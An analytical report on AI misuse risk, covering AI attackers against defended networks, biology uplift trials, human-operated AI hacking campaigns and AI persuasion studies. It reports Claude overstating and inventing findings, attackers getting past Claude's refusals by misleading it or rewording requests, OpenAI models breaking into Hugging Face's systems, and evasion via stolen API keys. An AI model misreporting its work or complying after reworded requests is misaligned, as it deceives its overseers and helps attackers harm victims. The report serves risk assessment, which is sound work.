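If the model would otherwise always succeed, at a cost of $168 spread evenly over the attack, the results are:

| Chance of catching each action | Chance that the attack succeeds | Average model cost per success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 82% | About $190 |
| 1% | 13% | About $540 |
| 5% | 0.004% | About $480,000 |

The number of actions is invented, and a careful attacker could reduce it. The example shows why a perfect record on Zero Energy is compatible with very different results on defended networks. It also shows that moderately good detection might not be enough. An attacker who fails seven times in eight but does not care which company they break into could keep trying, unless each failure helped investigators find them or led OpenAI to close their account.

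There is some evidence that AI attackers who do well on a passive network can do much worse when the network responds. The security company Alias Robotics tested AI attackers against an automated defender that changed the network's settings during the attack, and reports in *The Unfair Advantage in Cyber Defense* that the attackers' success rate fell to between 0% and 55%, depending on the configuration. The company was promoting its own technology, and the range is too wide to show much about how a typical organisation would do against GPT-6.2 Astra.

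Models can pass isolated tests of stealth. Even Gemini 2.0 Flash did better at avoiding detection than at most other skills, and Irregular's single-task challenges for GPT-6 Astra included evasion. It is uncertain whether a model can stay hidden throughout a long attack while people are looking for it. Before 2026, there was a similar gap between isolated hacking skills and complete attacks. That gap closed on The Last Ones and Zero Energy within months of the first partial success, so the gap in stealth may not last either.

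The lack of defenders in AISI's test matters less for the many organisations that have nobody watching their networks around the clock. Their networks may also be easier to break into than Zero Energy was. The NCSC responded to the results by urging organisations to revisit their risk assessments. AISI had said in April that it would build ranges with active monitoring and real-time responses to attacks, which would cover the largest remaining difference between its tests and real attacks.

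## Is biological knowledge dangerous without laboratory skill?

An AI system can carry out a cyberattack entirely by computer, but making a biological weapon involves physical work in a laboratory. AI systems now outscore expert virologists on hard questions about such work. But in the largest laboratory trial so far, beginners with AI models from 2025 were no more likely to finish the main tasks than beginners with only the internet. Biology therefore offers some of the best support for the view that gaps in competence keep AI systems with uneven abilities safe. That support weakened during 2026, and it applies much less to people who already have laboratory skills.

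### Tacit knowledge

Written instructions leave out much of what makes an experiment work. A biologist who has grown cells for years may see at a glance that a batch is unhealthy without being able to explain how. Researchers call this skill tacit knowledge. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) describes three types: expert judgment that someone could write down but usually hasn't, physical skill such as muscle memory, and know-how that is spread across a team.

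Many biosecurity researchers think the need for tacit knowledge limits misuse. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence scholar, has warned that weapons possible in theory often fail in practice. She argues that living organisms are sensitive to handling and behave unpredictably, and that a lack of experienced people is the greatest barrier to making biological weapons. Olvera adds in *Tacit Knowledge* that people learn laboratory skills from hands-on mentors, and that current AI training misses these skills. If this is right, an AI system could be trained on everything written about viruses and still not enable a beginner to grow one.

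Jia and colleagues, who write for SecureBio, think people overrate the barrier because they treat very different skills as one. They estimate how long each takes to learn:

| Skill | Time to learn |
| --- | --- |
| Manual techniques | Days with supervision, weeks without |
| Carrying out a procedure in order and on time | Weeks to months |
| Recognising common failures | Weeks to months |
| Adapting a procedure to local conditions | Months to years |
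| Diagnosing failures that nobody has documented | Years |

They argue that the simplest ways to misuse biology need only the basic skills, which are common. American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, but most of those graduates had teachers and equipped laboratories. The figure is therefore better evidence that many people already have some of these skills than that a beginner could quickly learn them alone.

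Other technologies also weakened the barrier before AI did. Revill and Jefferson argued that information technology had already eroded some kinds of tacit knowledge. An online video, for example, can show a technique that is hard to describe in writing.

### What the Virology Capabilities Test measures

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) covers practical laboratory problems. A typical question describes an experiment and asks which factors the researcher should change, according to a SecureBio researcher in *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*. Virology experts wrote and reviewed the questions, leaving out explicitly hazardous material. The full test has 279 questions, 172 of which require the model to interpret images, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

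The human comparison group was PhD-level virologists, who answered questions in their own narrow specialities. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that they had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use any resource except AI models or colleagues. The virologists averaged 21.6%.

In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of the virologists who took the same biology test, according to METR (2026). SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives GPT-5.6 Sol's later score on that test as about 54%. GPT-6 Astra scored about 58% and GPT-6.2 Astra about 61%. GPT-6.2 Astra also scored about 61% on a new version that is harder to pass by shortcuts, so test-taking tricks probably explain little of its lead. It did worse than earlier models on two other biology tests. SecureBio concluded that its biological abilities were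 not a distinct step up.

The experts could have judged most statements correctly despite their low average, because an answer counts only if it identifies every correct statement among the 4 to 10 listed. If a question has five statements and someone judges each independently, a score of 21.6% requires being right about 74% of the time on each statement, and a score of 61% requires about 91%. The model's lead is real, but all-or-nothing scoring makes it look larger than it would if each statement counted separately.

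SecureBio's scores are also refusal-corrected, meaning that they leave out questions the model refused to answer:

refusal-corrected score = correct answers / (all questions − refusals)

If a model refuses 40 of 100 questions and gets 36 of the other 60 right, its refusal-corrected score is 60%, though it answered only 36% of the questions correctly. This score is a sensible measure of what a model knows, but it overstates how much help the public could get. The 61% for GPT-6.2 Astra also came from a version with OpenAI's biological filters switched off.

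Comparisons between models can mislead too, because a model may refuse the questions it would have got wrong. In its assessment of GPT-5.5, SecureBio found that Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.4 refused 35% to 90% of the questions on two other tests and scored higher than GPT-5.5 on the ones they answered.

### Beginners working at a computer

A model's score does not show how much a beginner could learn from it. Zhang and colleagues studied this with 57 people who had little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Some could use several models from 2025, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, while the others had only the internet. Some tasks were short questions, including ones from the VCT, and others involved programming and took up to 13 hours.

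Zhang and colleagues estimate that AI made the beginners 4.16 times as accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). With AI, the beginners did better than the experts on three of the four tests that had an expert baseline. Yet the models often did better alone than when beginners used them, which suggests that the beginners weren't using them as effectively as they could. Despite the models' safeguards, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information.

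The critique *Novice Uplift?* puts the underlying accuracy at about 5% without AI and 17% with it, a smaller ratio of about 3.4. At 17%, beginners with AI still got most answers wrong. They can beat experts on an all-or-nothing test with quite low accuracy, and these experts had no AI.

UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, draws on two years of tests. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*, non-experts were almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for recreating a virus with AI as with the internet alone. AISI tested this ability in a real laboratory. Writing a workable plan is much easier than carrying it out, but AISI also reported that "novices can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" with AI help.

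### The Active Site trial

Before 2026, the few published studies of AI help in wet labs (laboratories where people handle chemicals and living material) were short or had no more than about ten participants. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger randomised trial, run by the nonprofit Active Site.

The trial recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to two groups. The 77 people in the AI group could use the internet and the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, with safety filters off, while the other 76 could use only the internet. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They received safety training but no scientific instruction, and had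 to work out for themselves which materials to use. The people who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

Participants attempted five tasks that modelled steps in making a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure was whether someone completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four people in the AI group did so (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group (6.6%).

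So few people finished that the comparison is very imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the groups runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data fit both AI greatly hindering participants and AI greatly helping them. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the 6.6% rate they saw in the internet group, they would have had a 36% chance of detecting a real rise to about 12%, and a 73% chance of detecting a rise to about 17%.

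Other measures favoured AI slightly. In the AI group, 68.8% of people succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the internet group, a difference that just missed statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner on average. Across the tasks, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked.

Hong and colleagues combined the results from all five tasks in a statistical analysis they had not planned in advance. They estimate that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That is fairly good evidence against a huge benefit from mid-2025 models, and weak evidence for a modest one. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* likewise reports a positive trend that was not statistically significant.

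The trial was easier than a real attempt in some ways, because Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials and split the work into separate tasks that participants did not have to combine into a complete project. It was harder in other ways, because participants could not study between sessions or ask anyone for help, and they had only eight weeks, while a determined person might spend much longer.

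Few people had predicted the result. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, surveyed 77 people before the results were in, including 30 superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions. These were the median forecasts of how many participants would complete the core tasks:

| Group | Internet only | Internet and AI |
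| --- | --- | --- |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists were the least accurate, even though they knew the work best. There were only 17 of them, however. People who have used a skill for years may forget how hard it was to learn, as would be expected if much of their knowledge is tacit.

### Bad advice or clumsy hands?

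The result may reflect a lack of knowledge as well as skill. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a later analysis conducted jointly by SecureBio and RAND, examined the participants' conversations with AI and their laboratory notebooks. It suggests that the AI models often failed to supply the knowledge participants needed.

Rodriguez and colleagues concentrated on the DNA task. Before doing any laboratory work, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA and the right way to join them. They could do this entirely on a computer, so AI should have been especially useful. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having chosen correctly, but many of them had requested several pieces of DNA and later used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 used both the right pieces and the right method in their final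 attempt.

Twelve people completed the task, so the success rate at the hands-on stage was 21% of the original 56 people, or 41% of the 29 who had a workable plan. The higher figure may overestimate what better advice would achieve, because people who planned correctly may also have been more careful in the laboratory. Even so, it suggests that the trial overstated how much a lack of physical skill held people back.

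Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes they found. The 2025 models were also much worse at handling badly written questions, which matters because beginners often do not know what to ask. Better advice might therefore have helped more people reach the hands-on stage, though a new trial could still find that they failed there.

No comparable trial of 2026 models appears to have been published. Randomised trials usually lag behind the technology. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (2026) found that the median randomised trial of a medical AI system tested a model that was 21 months old at publication, compared with three months for the median preprint. A developer that cites the Active Site result to reassure people about a new model is relying on evidence about models several generations older.

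Parry and colleagues asked forecasters what would happen if Active Site repeated the trial. The median prediction for the AI group was a success rate of 7% in 2026 and 11% in 2030, but the forecasters had not seen the later analysis of the models' mistakes. If a repeat found that AI raised success from 5% to 25%, their median estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 would rise from 0.3% to 0.7%. An outbreak counted as large if it caused at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage, and laboratory accidents counted as human-caused.

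### People who already have training

Someone who can already work in a laboratory has much of the skill that AI lacks, and may need only a missing piece of knowledge. A simple calculation shows why this matters. Suppose success requires both a sound plan and competent laboratory work, and AI raises the chance of a sound plan from 20% to 80%:

| Person | Chance of competent laboratory work | Success without AI | Success with AI |
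| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Beginner | 10% | 2% | 8% |
| Trained biologist | 80% | 16% | 64% |

In this invented example, AI makes both people four times as likely to succeed, but it adds 6 percentage points to the beginner's chance and 48 to the biologist's. A real biologist would probably benefit less, because they would start with a better plan. There are also far more beginners than biologists. Still, a trial of beginners could find almost no effect from a model that makes a large difference to someone with training.

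*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that people with basic university training in biology may benefit more than beginners because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. Hong and colleagues similarly say that experts can more easily recognise and ignore bad advice. Neither their trial nor the study by Zhang and colleagues tested these claims, because both recruited beginners.

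AI can help trained people with laboratory methods in ordinary research. OpenAI's *Accelerating biological research in the wet lab* describes work with Red Queen Bio, a biosecurity start-up, to test whether GPT-5 could make a standard DNA procedure more efficient. Over several rounds of real experiments, the model proposed changes, analysed the results and found a new way to improve the procedure. Skilled people were already involved, so the experiment shows what a model can add to a competent team.

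Models do less well when they have to decide what to do next. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave AI agents the records of 20 real laboratory projects up to a point where the researchers made a decision, and asked the agents to choose the next step. GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of the grading criteria, which were based on what the laboratory actually did, and Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5%. The agents interpreted past experiments well, and their responses to a one-sentence hint showed that they often had the knowledge they needed.

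That pattern fits a gap in judgment more than a gap in knowledge. But Reilly and colleagues made tasks harder if a model passed them too easily, which partly explains the low scores. A laboratory's actual decision was also not necessarily the best one.

Trained people can supply some of this judgment themselves, but they still have to wait for experiments. Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT found that researchers use AI a great deal but get less help from it in the laboratory.

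### What biological design models require of their users

Biological design models are the clearest example of narrow ability. They learn patterns from data such as protein sequences, then propose new sequences or predict what a given sequence will do. A model like ESM3, which designs proteins and falls below the EU's compute threshold, may be far better at this than any person, but it cannot plan a project or notice that a user has asked for the wrong thing.

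The user of a design tool still has to decide what to design, judge the results and do the laboratory work. The hardest part may be working out, when a design fails, whether the fault lies in the design or in the way the user made and tested it. Since the design is new, nobody will have documented that failure. Jia and colleagues think this kind of troubleshooting takes years to learn.

These models are therefore little use to beginners, but they could let an expert attempt something that would otherwise be too slow or too difficult. Like MegaSyn, they support the narrow-skills view, but far fewer people could use them well than can download them.

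General-purpose AI is reducing the need for programming skill. SecureBio asked GPT-6.2 Astra to rebuild published biological AI tools using only the scientific papers that described them. A version without safeguards scored between 77.9% and 106.6% across the tasks, and some of its tools outperformed the originals. Biologists who cannot program may therefore no longer need a programmer's help.

Better software still needs data. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) calls data a critical bottleneck for biological AI and predicts that gaps in it will widen the divide between open and proprietary models. Much of the missing data has to come from new experiments, so anyone who wants to go well beyond published tools will probably need a laboratory.

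### Whether the gap between knowing and doing is closing

The part of the gap that depends on advice is closing quickly. Models gave beginners the wrong plan in 2025 but avoided many of the same mistakes in 2026. They may also be getting better at interpreting laboratory results. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced a test of 100 routine tasks based on raw and often messy experimental data. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra improved on GPT-5.6 Sol but that models still fall short in some areas. A model that could reliably tell a beginner what had gone wrong would do some of a mentor's work.

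Robots can do laboratory work that would otherwise require manual skills that advice alone cannot provide. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University built AutoDNA, a laboratory in which AI agents turn requests written in ordinary language into experiments, plan the work and control the equipment. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, argues that such laboratories reduce the practical skill their users need, which could widen access to dangerous work as well as useful research.

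People still built and configured the laboratory, prepared and replenished its supplies, interpreted some of the results and stepped in when equipment failed. The demonstrations involved only DNA and similar molecules, not living cells or animals. As Turner points out, the study does not show that a beginner could do dangerous work this way. Sisson (2026), in *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed*, describes other automated laboratories that run around the clock but still depend on people to repair them.

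Laboratory automation moves much of the tacit knowledge from the person who wants an experiment to the people who build and maintain the laboratory. An attacker who sets up a private automated laboratory still needs the expertise to build it and keep it running, which rules out most beginners. A cloud laboratory, which runs experiments for remote customers, already has that expertise, so its customers may need very little laboratory skill. However, its staff can ask what an experiment is for and refuse to run it.

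## Do human operators fill the gaps?

In the cyberattacks that AI companies and security firms have documented since 2025, people supplied much of what the AI systems lacked, sometimes by working for only a few minutes at a time. A model's failure at one step offers no protection if a person can do that step instead. But people can lose their nerve, make mistakes or get arrested, so an attack that needs a person may be easier to stop.

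### What a person adds

The widest public record of how people and models share this work is Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It found that people still chose the targets, reviewed the results and decided how to make money from them, while models did a growing share of everything else. How much protection this leaves depends on how scarce each human contribution is, and whether AI is making it less necessary:

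| What a person adds | How scarce is it? | Is AI reducing the need for it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A target | Not scarce, since anyone with a motive can name one | Partly. AI can find weakly defended organisations, but people usually still choose |
| Access | Easy to get at careless organisations, hard at careful ones | Yes, where a search for exposed passwords is enough |
| Money | Scarce for weapons programmes, much less so for hacking | Yes for labour, but not for materials or equipment |
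| Physical work | Scarce when it takes training and a laboratory | Very little so far |
| Checking of errors | Depends on how quickly a mistake shows | Yes in hacking, less in biology |
| Persistence | Scarce, because few people will work at one goal for months | Yes, more than for anything else here |
| Judgment | Scarce | Partly. Models suggest what to do next, and people make the largest decisions |

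Persistence has changed most. Anthropic describes a group of Chinese-speaking hackers whose AI systems kept looking for software flaws while the operators were away. Money also matters less than it did. Labour used to be a large part of the cost of hacking, but GPT-6.2 Astra's typical run on the Zero Energy network cost only $168. Some attackers avoided paying even that by stealing API keys, the codes that let a customer's software use a model, so that the customer was billed instead.

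Checking a model's output is much easier in hacking than in biology. An attacker can find out in seconds whether a stolen password works, and one Russian-speaking criminal had software re-test each finding automatically. Someone growing cells may wait days to learn that a model's advice was wrong, and then not know why. The laboratory trials with novices also suggest that a willing operator cannot fill the gaps without skill.

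### The espionage campaign of 2025

In the best-known case, Anthropic noticed in mid-September 2025 that hackers were using its programming tool, Claude Code, to break into other organisations' networks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a group backed by the Chinese state. The hackers targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful.

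The hackers picked the targets and built software that divided each attack into small tasks for copies of Claude. They misled Claude about the purpose of the work because it would otherwise have refused. Claude then surveyed the targets' systems, found weaknesses, broke in, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data by its intelligence value. It also kept records, so an operation could resume after a break or pass to another person.

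Anthropic estimates that people made perhaps four to six critical decisions in each hacking campaign. They approved the move from studying a network to attacking it, the use of stolen passwords, and the final choice of which data to take. Two examples show how little time this took:

| Part of the attack | Claude's work | The operator's work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Finding a weakness and breaking in | 1 to 4 hours | 2 to 10 minutes |
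| Searching and copying a database | 2 to 6 hours | 5 to 20 minutes |

If the operator's shortest time goes with Claude's shortest, and the longest with the longest, the operator spent one minute for every 18 to 30 minutes that Claude worked. At that ratio, one person could in principle supervise about 20 such operations at once.

Anthropic also estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. This widely quoted figure is a poor measure of how much the campaign depended on people. Choosing a target takes far less time than searching a network, but a campaign can't start without a target. The figure also seems to leave out the work of building the software that directed Claude.

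The hackers had to check every result because Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made things up. For example, it reported passwords that did not work and presented publicly available information as an important discovery. Anthropic considered this need for checking an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. The hackers evidently caught the errors, at least in the few cases where they got in.

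### Doubts about Anthropic's account

Heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* reported that Kevin Beaumont, a security expert, criticised Anthropic for publishing none of the technical traces that would let others look for the same attackers. Another researcher, Daniel Card, called the announcement a marketing stunt. According to The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told a worried US senator that people who wanted regulatory capture were playing him. Meta competed with Anthropic, and both companies had an interest in the story.

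Others accepted that the attack had happened but doubted that Claude had done so much of it. Katerina Mitrokotsa, a cybersecurity professor at the University of St. Gallen, said in Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack* that the attack looked like "a hybrid model", with people supervising the critical decisions. Mitrokotsa found the 90% figure hard to accept because Claude's errors needed manual correction, and thought existing automation could have saved a similar amount of work. Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia University and NYU, found the attacks trivial but was alarmed by how far the AI had directed them.

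Anthropic first wrote that Claude had made thousands of requests per second, and corrected this a day later to thousands of requests, often several per second. The lack of technical evidence is a more serious problem than this error, because outsiders could not check how the work was divided between Claude and its operators. The doubt that a model could link the stages of an attack is weaker now that newer models have done so unaided on AISI's test networks, though that does not prove what Claude did in 2025. But Mitrokotsa's hybrid is close to what Anthropic described, and even a figure much lower than 80% would mean that a few people had supervised a great deal of work.

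### Lone operators

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) describes a case from earlier that year in which a single criminal used Claude Code to steal data from organisations including healthcare providers and emergency services, then threatened to publish it. The criminal targeted at least 17 organisations and sometimes demanded more than $500,000. Anthropic thought such an operation would otherwise have needed a team.

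Claude made some of the decisions as well as doing the work. It chose which data to take, studied the victims' finances to decide how much to demand, and wrote the threats. Anthropic later said that people were still closely involved in directing this kind of attack, much more than in the espionage campaign.

A breach of Mexican government networks between December 2025 and February 2026 left better records. The security firm Gambit Security recovered the attacker's logs, and Hackread's *Hacker Used Claude Code, GPT-4.1 to Exfiltrate Hundreds of Millions ...* summarises them. One person broke into nine government agencies by giving AI systems 1,088 written instructions, and the systems carried out 5,317 commands in response over 34 sessions. Claude Code ran about 75% of the remote commands.

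That works out at about 32 instructions per session and five commands per instruction, so this operator was at the keyboard throughout. This is far more than four to six decisions per campaign, though the counts measure different things, since an instruction may be a routine follow-up. According to Security Boulevard's *Hacker Uses Claude, ChatGPT AI Chatbots to Breach Mexican Government Systems*, the AI systems also produced thousands of reports that included advice on which internal systems to attack next.

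Mexico's tax authority and electoral institute both dismissed the reported breach, according to SC Media. Gambit also had a commercial interest in publicizing it, having announced $61 million in funding a week before it published. But Anthropic investigated the claims and banned the accounts involved, which is some confirmation that the activity took place, but not of how much data the hacker took.

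Close human supervision did not make attacks less harmful. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that a person had directed every step in several of the most serious breaches it found. Autonomy lets an attacker reach more victims at lower cost, but the harm to each victim depends mostly on what the attacker gains access to and how they use it.

### The Binance theft

The largest theft of 2026 owed much less to AI. On 29 October, hackers stole $6.3 billion in cryptocurrency from Binance, the world's largest crypto exchange. The Korea Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $6.3 bil. attack* (2026) gives the company's account of how they prepared:

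| Date | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| June | An employee downloaded a tool that the hackers had tampered with. Binance replaced the device, but the hackers had learned who worked on its wallets, which hold the currency |
| September | A second engineer downloaded malicious software after interviewing for an invented job, which included a video meeting with the supposed chief executive |
| 20 October | The hackers used that engineer's computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of two more computers |
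| 29 October | They began moving currency out, and continued for nearly four hours |

The FBI blamed a North Korean group, but North Korea rejected the accusation. People had spent more than four months finding the right employees and winning one engineer's trust. The AI tool, which belonged to the victim, appears in only one step.

Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, said in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that the other steps were all familiar and that "none of it required a model". The hackers may still have used AI privately, even if they didn't need it. Another 2026 theft followed a similar pattern. The Record reported that North Korean hackers took more than $280 million from the cryptocurrency platform Drift after six months of preparation, during which people with convincing professional backgrounds met its staff at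 conferences in several countries.

An organisation with money, patience and skilled staff can therefore do enormous damage with little help from AI. These thefts also show that the hardest human contributions to replace are ones like building a relationship with an engineer over several weeks. A model that can take over a test network in 15 hours has not shown that it can do this. However, the same hackers could use such a model once they were inside, and would need fewer people for the technical work.

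### Expert skill for novices or scale for experts

An AI system might turn a novice into a competent attacker, or let an already competent one attack many more targets. The 2025 espionage campaign fits the second pattern. So does a Russian-speaking group that Anthropic linked to state espionage in 2026. The group already had its own tools for breaking in, and used AI to rebuild them whenever security software detected them. Its plans and attacks covered more than 20 organisations.

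The first pattern also has real examples, mostly involving less serious harm. In August 2025, Anthropic described someone who sold ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until they pay, for $400 to $1,200, and who apparently could not have built or repaired its main components without Claude. Anthropic also found North Koreans holding technical jobs at large American companies under false identities, although they could not write basic code without AI. AI had replaced years of training for them, but they were using it to earn salaries for the regime, which is far from catastrophic.

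Some of the most striking cases of 2026 involved individuals or small groups who already had some relevant knowledge. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* describes two Chinese undergraduates whose operation produced more than a dozen possible new software flaws in a month. The students were studying computer engineering, and one had been an intern at a security company. The hacker in Mexico gave the AI a 1,084-line hacking manual, so that person had at least some idea of what to ask for. AI gave these people something like a team, but the cases do not show that a complete beginner could have done the same.

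In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) looked for a more general pattern in 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned between March 2025 and March 2026. They scored each user from 0 to 100 on the threat they posed, the model's contribution and the possible impact. A user's technical skill correlated at only 0.28 with the rest of the score, so differences in skill accounted for about 8% of the variation (0.28²).

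This is evidence that less skilled people can get worrying help from a model. They may still do less damage than skilled people, since the score measures how concerning an account is and does not predict whether an attack will succeed. Most users wanted help with preparation. Only 54 of the 832 used a model to move from one computer to another inside a victim's network, and their average score was 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole group.

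The share of users with at least a medium score rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues say better detection may explain some of the rise, but they also saw more people of low and middling skill using models during live attacks. So far, the documented cases mostly show competent people using models to work at a larger scale, with signs that the skill required is falling. Anthropic found none of the hacking on its strongest models, so these cases may understate what an operator could do with one.

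### Whether needing a person preserves a check

People who think gaps in competence keep uneven systems safe can reasonably reply that, if an attack needs people, a model's weaknesses protect the public indirectly by forcing the attacker to depend on others. The law can deter the people involved, the police can catch them, and an accomplice may refuse to help or tell someone.

How well this works depends on the number of people. Suppose each person involved has a 10% chance of giving a plan away before it succeeds, whether through conscience or carelessness. With n people, the chance that the plan stays secret is:

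P = 0.9ⁿ

If each person involved in an attack independently had a 10% chance of stopping it, the chance that nobody would stop it is 35% for ten people, 73% for three and 90% for one. The 10% is invented, and real conspirators influence one another, but the chance clearly rises as the group shrinks. An AI system that replaces nine accomplices also removes nine people who might have stopped the attack. CSIS therefore suggests that tests of dangerous capabilities should record which human interventions an attack still requires.

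The lone operators show how far the number can fall:

| Case | People | Organisations affected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Extortion, 2025 | One | At least 17 targeted |
| Mexican government, 2025–26 | One | Nine breached, according to Gambit |
| Political hacking in Europe, 2026 | One | 42 targeted, at least 14 breached |

The last of these was a French-speaking hacktivist, or politically motivated hacker, who targeted European political parties, media and think tanks. Anthropic says this person also built a search engine that exposed supporters of a political movement by name. Lone hackers also broke into large organisations before AI, and nobody has tested how many people these attacks need with and without a model. The claim that the number is falling rests largely on Anthropic's judgment that such work used to take a team.

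One person can still be caught. Even with AI's help, the two students were careless enough that Anthropic worked out where they were studying, and a French-speaking criminal revealed the address of one of their own servers. But the hacktivist worked for a month on stolen API keys, which made the activity look like that of the keys' owners. AI companies usually can only ban the people they catch, which is a mild deterrent. Hackers who work for a government have even less to fear from foreign police. The FBI regularly names North Korean groups, but this did not protect Binance.

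The model and the company that runs it can replace part of the lost check. Schneier's *Claude Used to Hack Mexican Government* reports that Claude at first warned the user about malicious intent but eventually complied. When Claude refused a request, the hacker reworded it. An attacker can usually ask a model again after it refuses, whereas a human accomplice who refuses will remember the conversation and may go to the police.

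Monitoring by the company may catch an attack only after it has done harm. The company ended the 2025 espionage campaign after noticing the hackers' sustained activity, but they had already broken into several organisations. Monitoring would not help if attackers ran a model on their own computers.

Deterrence should work better where an attack needs materials and equipment. Someone who wants to make a biological weapon may have to deal with suppliers and laboratory staff, any of whom can ask questions, and AI has not yet made many of those people unnecessary. Deterrence works worst when nobody intended the attack. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, there was no criminal who could have been deterred or accomplice who could have refused to help.

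## Does persuasion need reliability?

An AI system can change someone's mind in about ten minutes of conversation, even if it gets some facts wrong. It doesn't need a laboratory, network access or a long plan. Unreliability therefore offers much less protection against persuasion than against hacking. In a 2023 post, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, predicted that AI would be capable of superhuman persuasion "well before it is superhuman at general intelligence" (quoted in Tadepalli 2026, *Where is all the AI persuasion?*). Experiments with text conversations have since supported much of this prediction. But persuasion also requires people to listen, and few people listen to AI persuaders outside experiments.

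### Why errors cost a persuader so little

A network attack fails if any essential step fails. In mass persuasion, the effects of separate conversations add up, so if one conversation in five achieves nothing, the campaign loses a fifth of its effect. A model's weak performance on long tasks also matters little when the whole task is one short chat.

This reasoning does not apply to someone who has to persuade one particular person, as the Binance hackers did with an engineer. They could not offset a failure with successes on other people, and a single mistake might have made the engineer suspicious. Most persuasion experiments measure average effects on many people, so they provide little evidence about that kind of task.

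### Measuring a change of mind

In a typical experiment, people rate their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100. Researchers then randomly assign them to chat with an AI system that argues for the statement or to have a conversation that does not try to persuade them, and ask for the rating again:

persuasive effect = average final rating after persuasion − average final rating in the control group

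An average effect of 10 points could mean that everyone moved by 10, or that one person in ten moved by 100 and nobody else moved. To see whether the change lasts, researchers contact the same people weeks or months later.

### What the experiments found

In the largest study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025), nearly 77,000 British adults talked to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and the average effect was 9.4 points. They were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) had found no clear advantage for interactive messages, but it was a much smaller study.

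Larger models were more persuasive, by about 1.6 points for each tenfold increase in training compute, but extra training often mattered more. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a second model to predict which of several replies would change someone's mind most, and used it to choose replies for a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B. That raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to 9, matching a 2024 version of GPT-4o. This is good evidence for the narrow-skills view, because the small model gained a strong hazardous skill without becoming generally capable.

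Effects on voting preferences were smaller. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes experiments by Hause Lin and colleagues around elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. In the American experiment, more than 2,300 people chatted with a model that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Support for the model's candidate rose by 2 to 3 points, which is more than political advertising usually achieves. In a similar test on a Massachusetts ballot measure about psychedelic drugs, the effect was more than 10 points, perhaps because people had weaker views on the measure.

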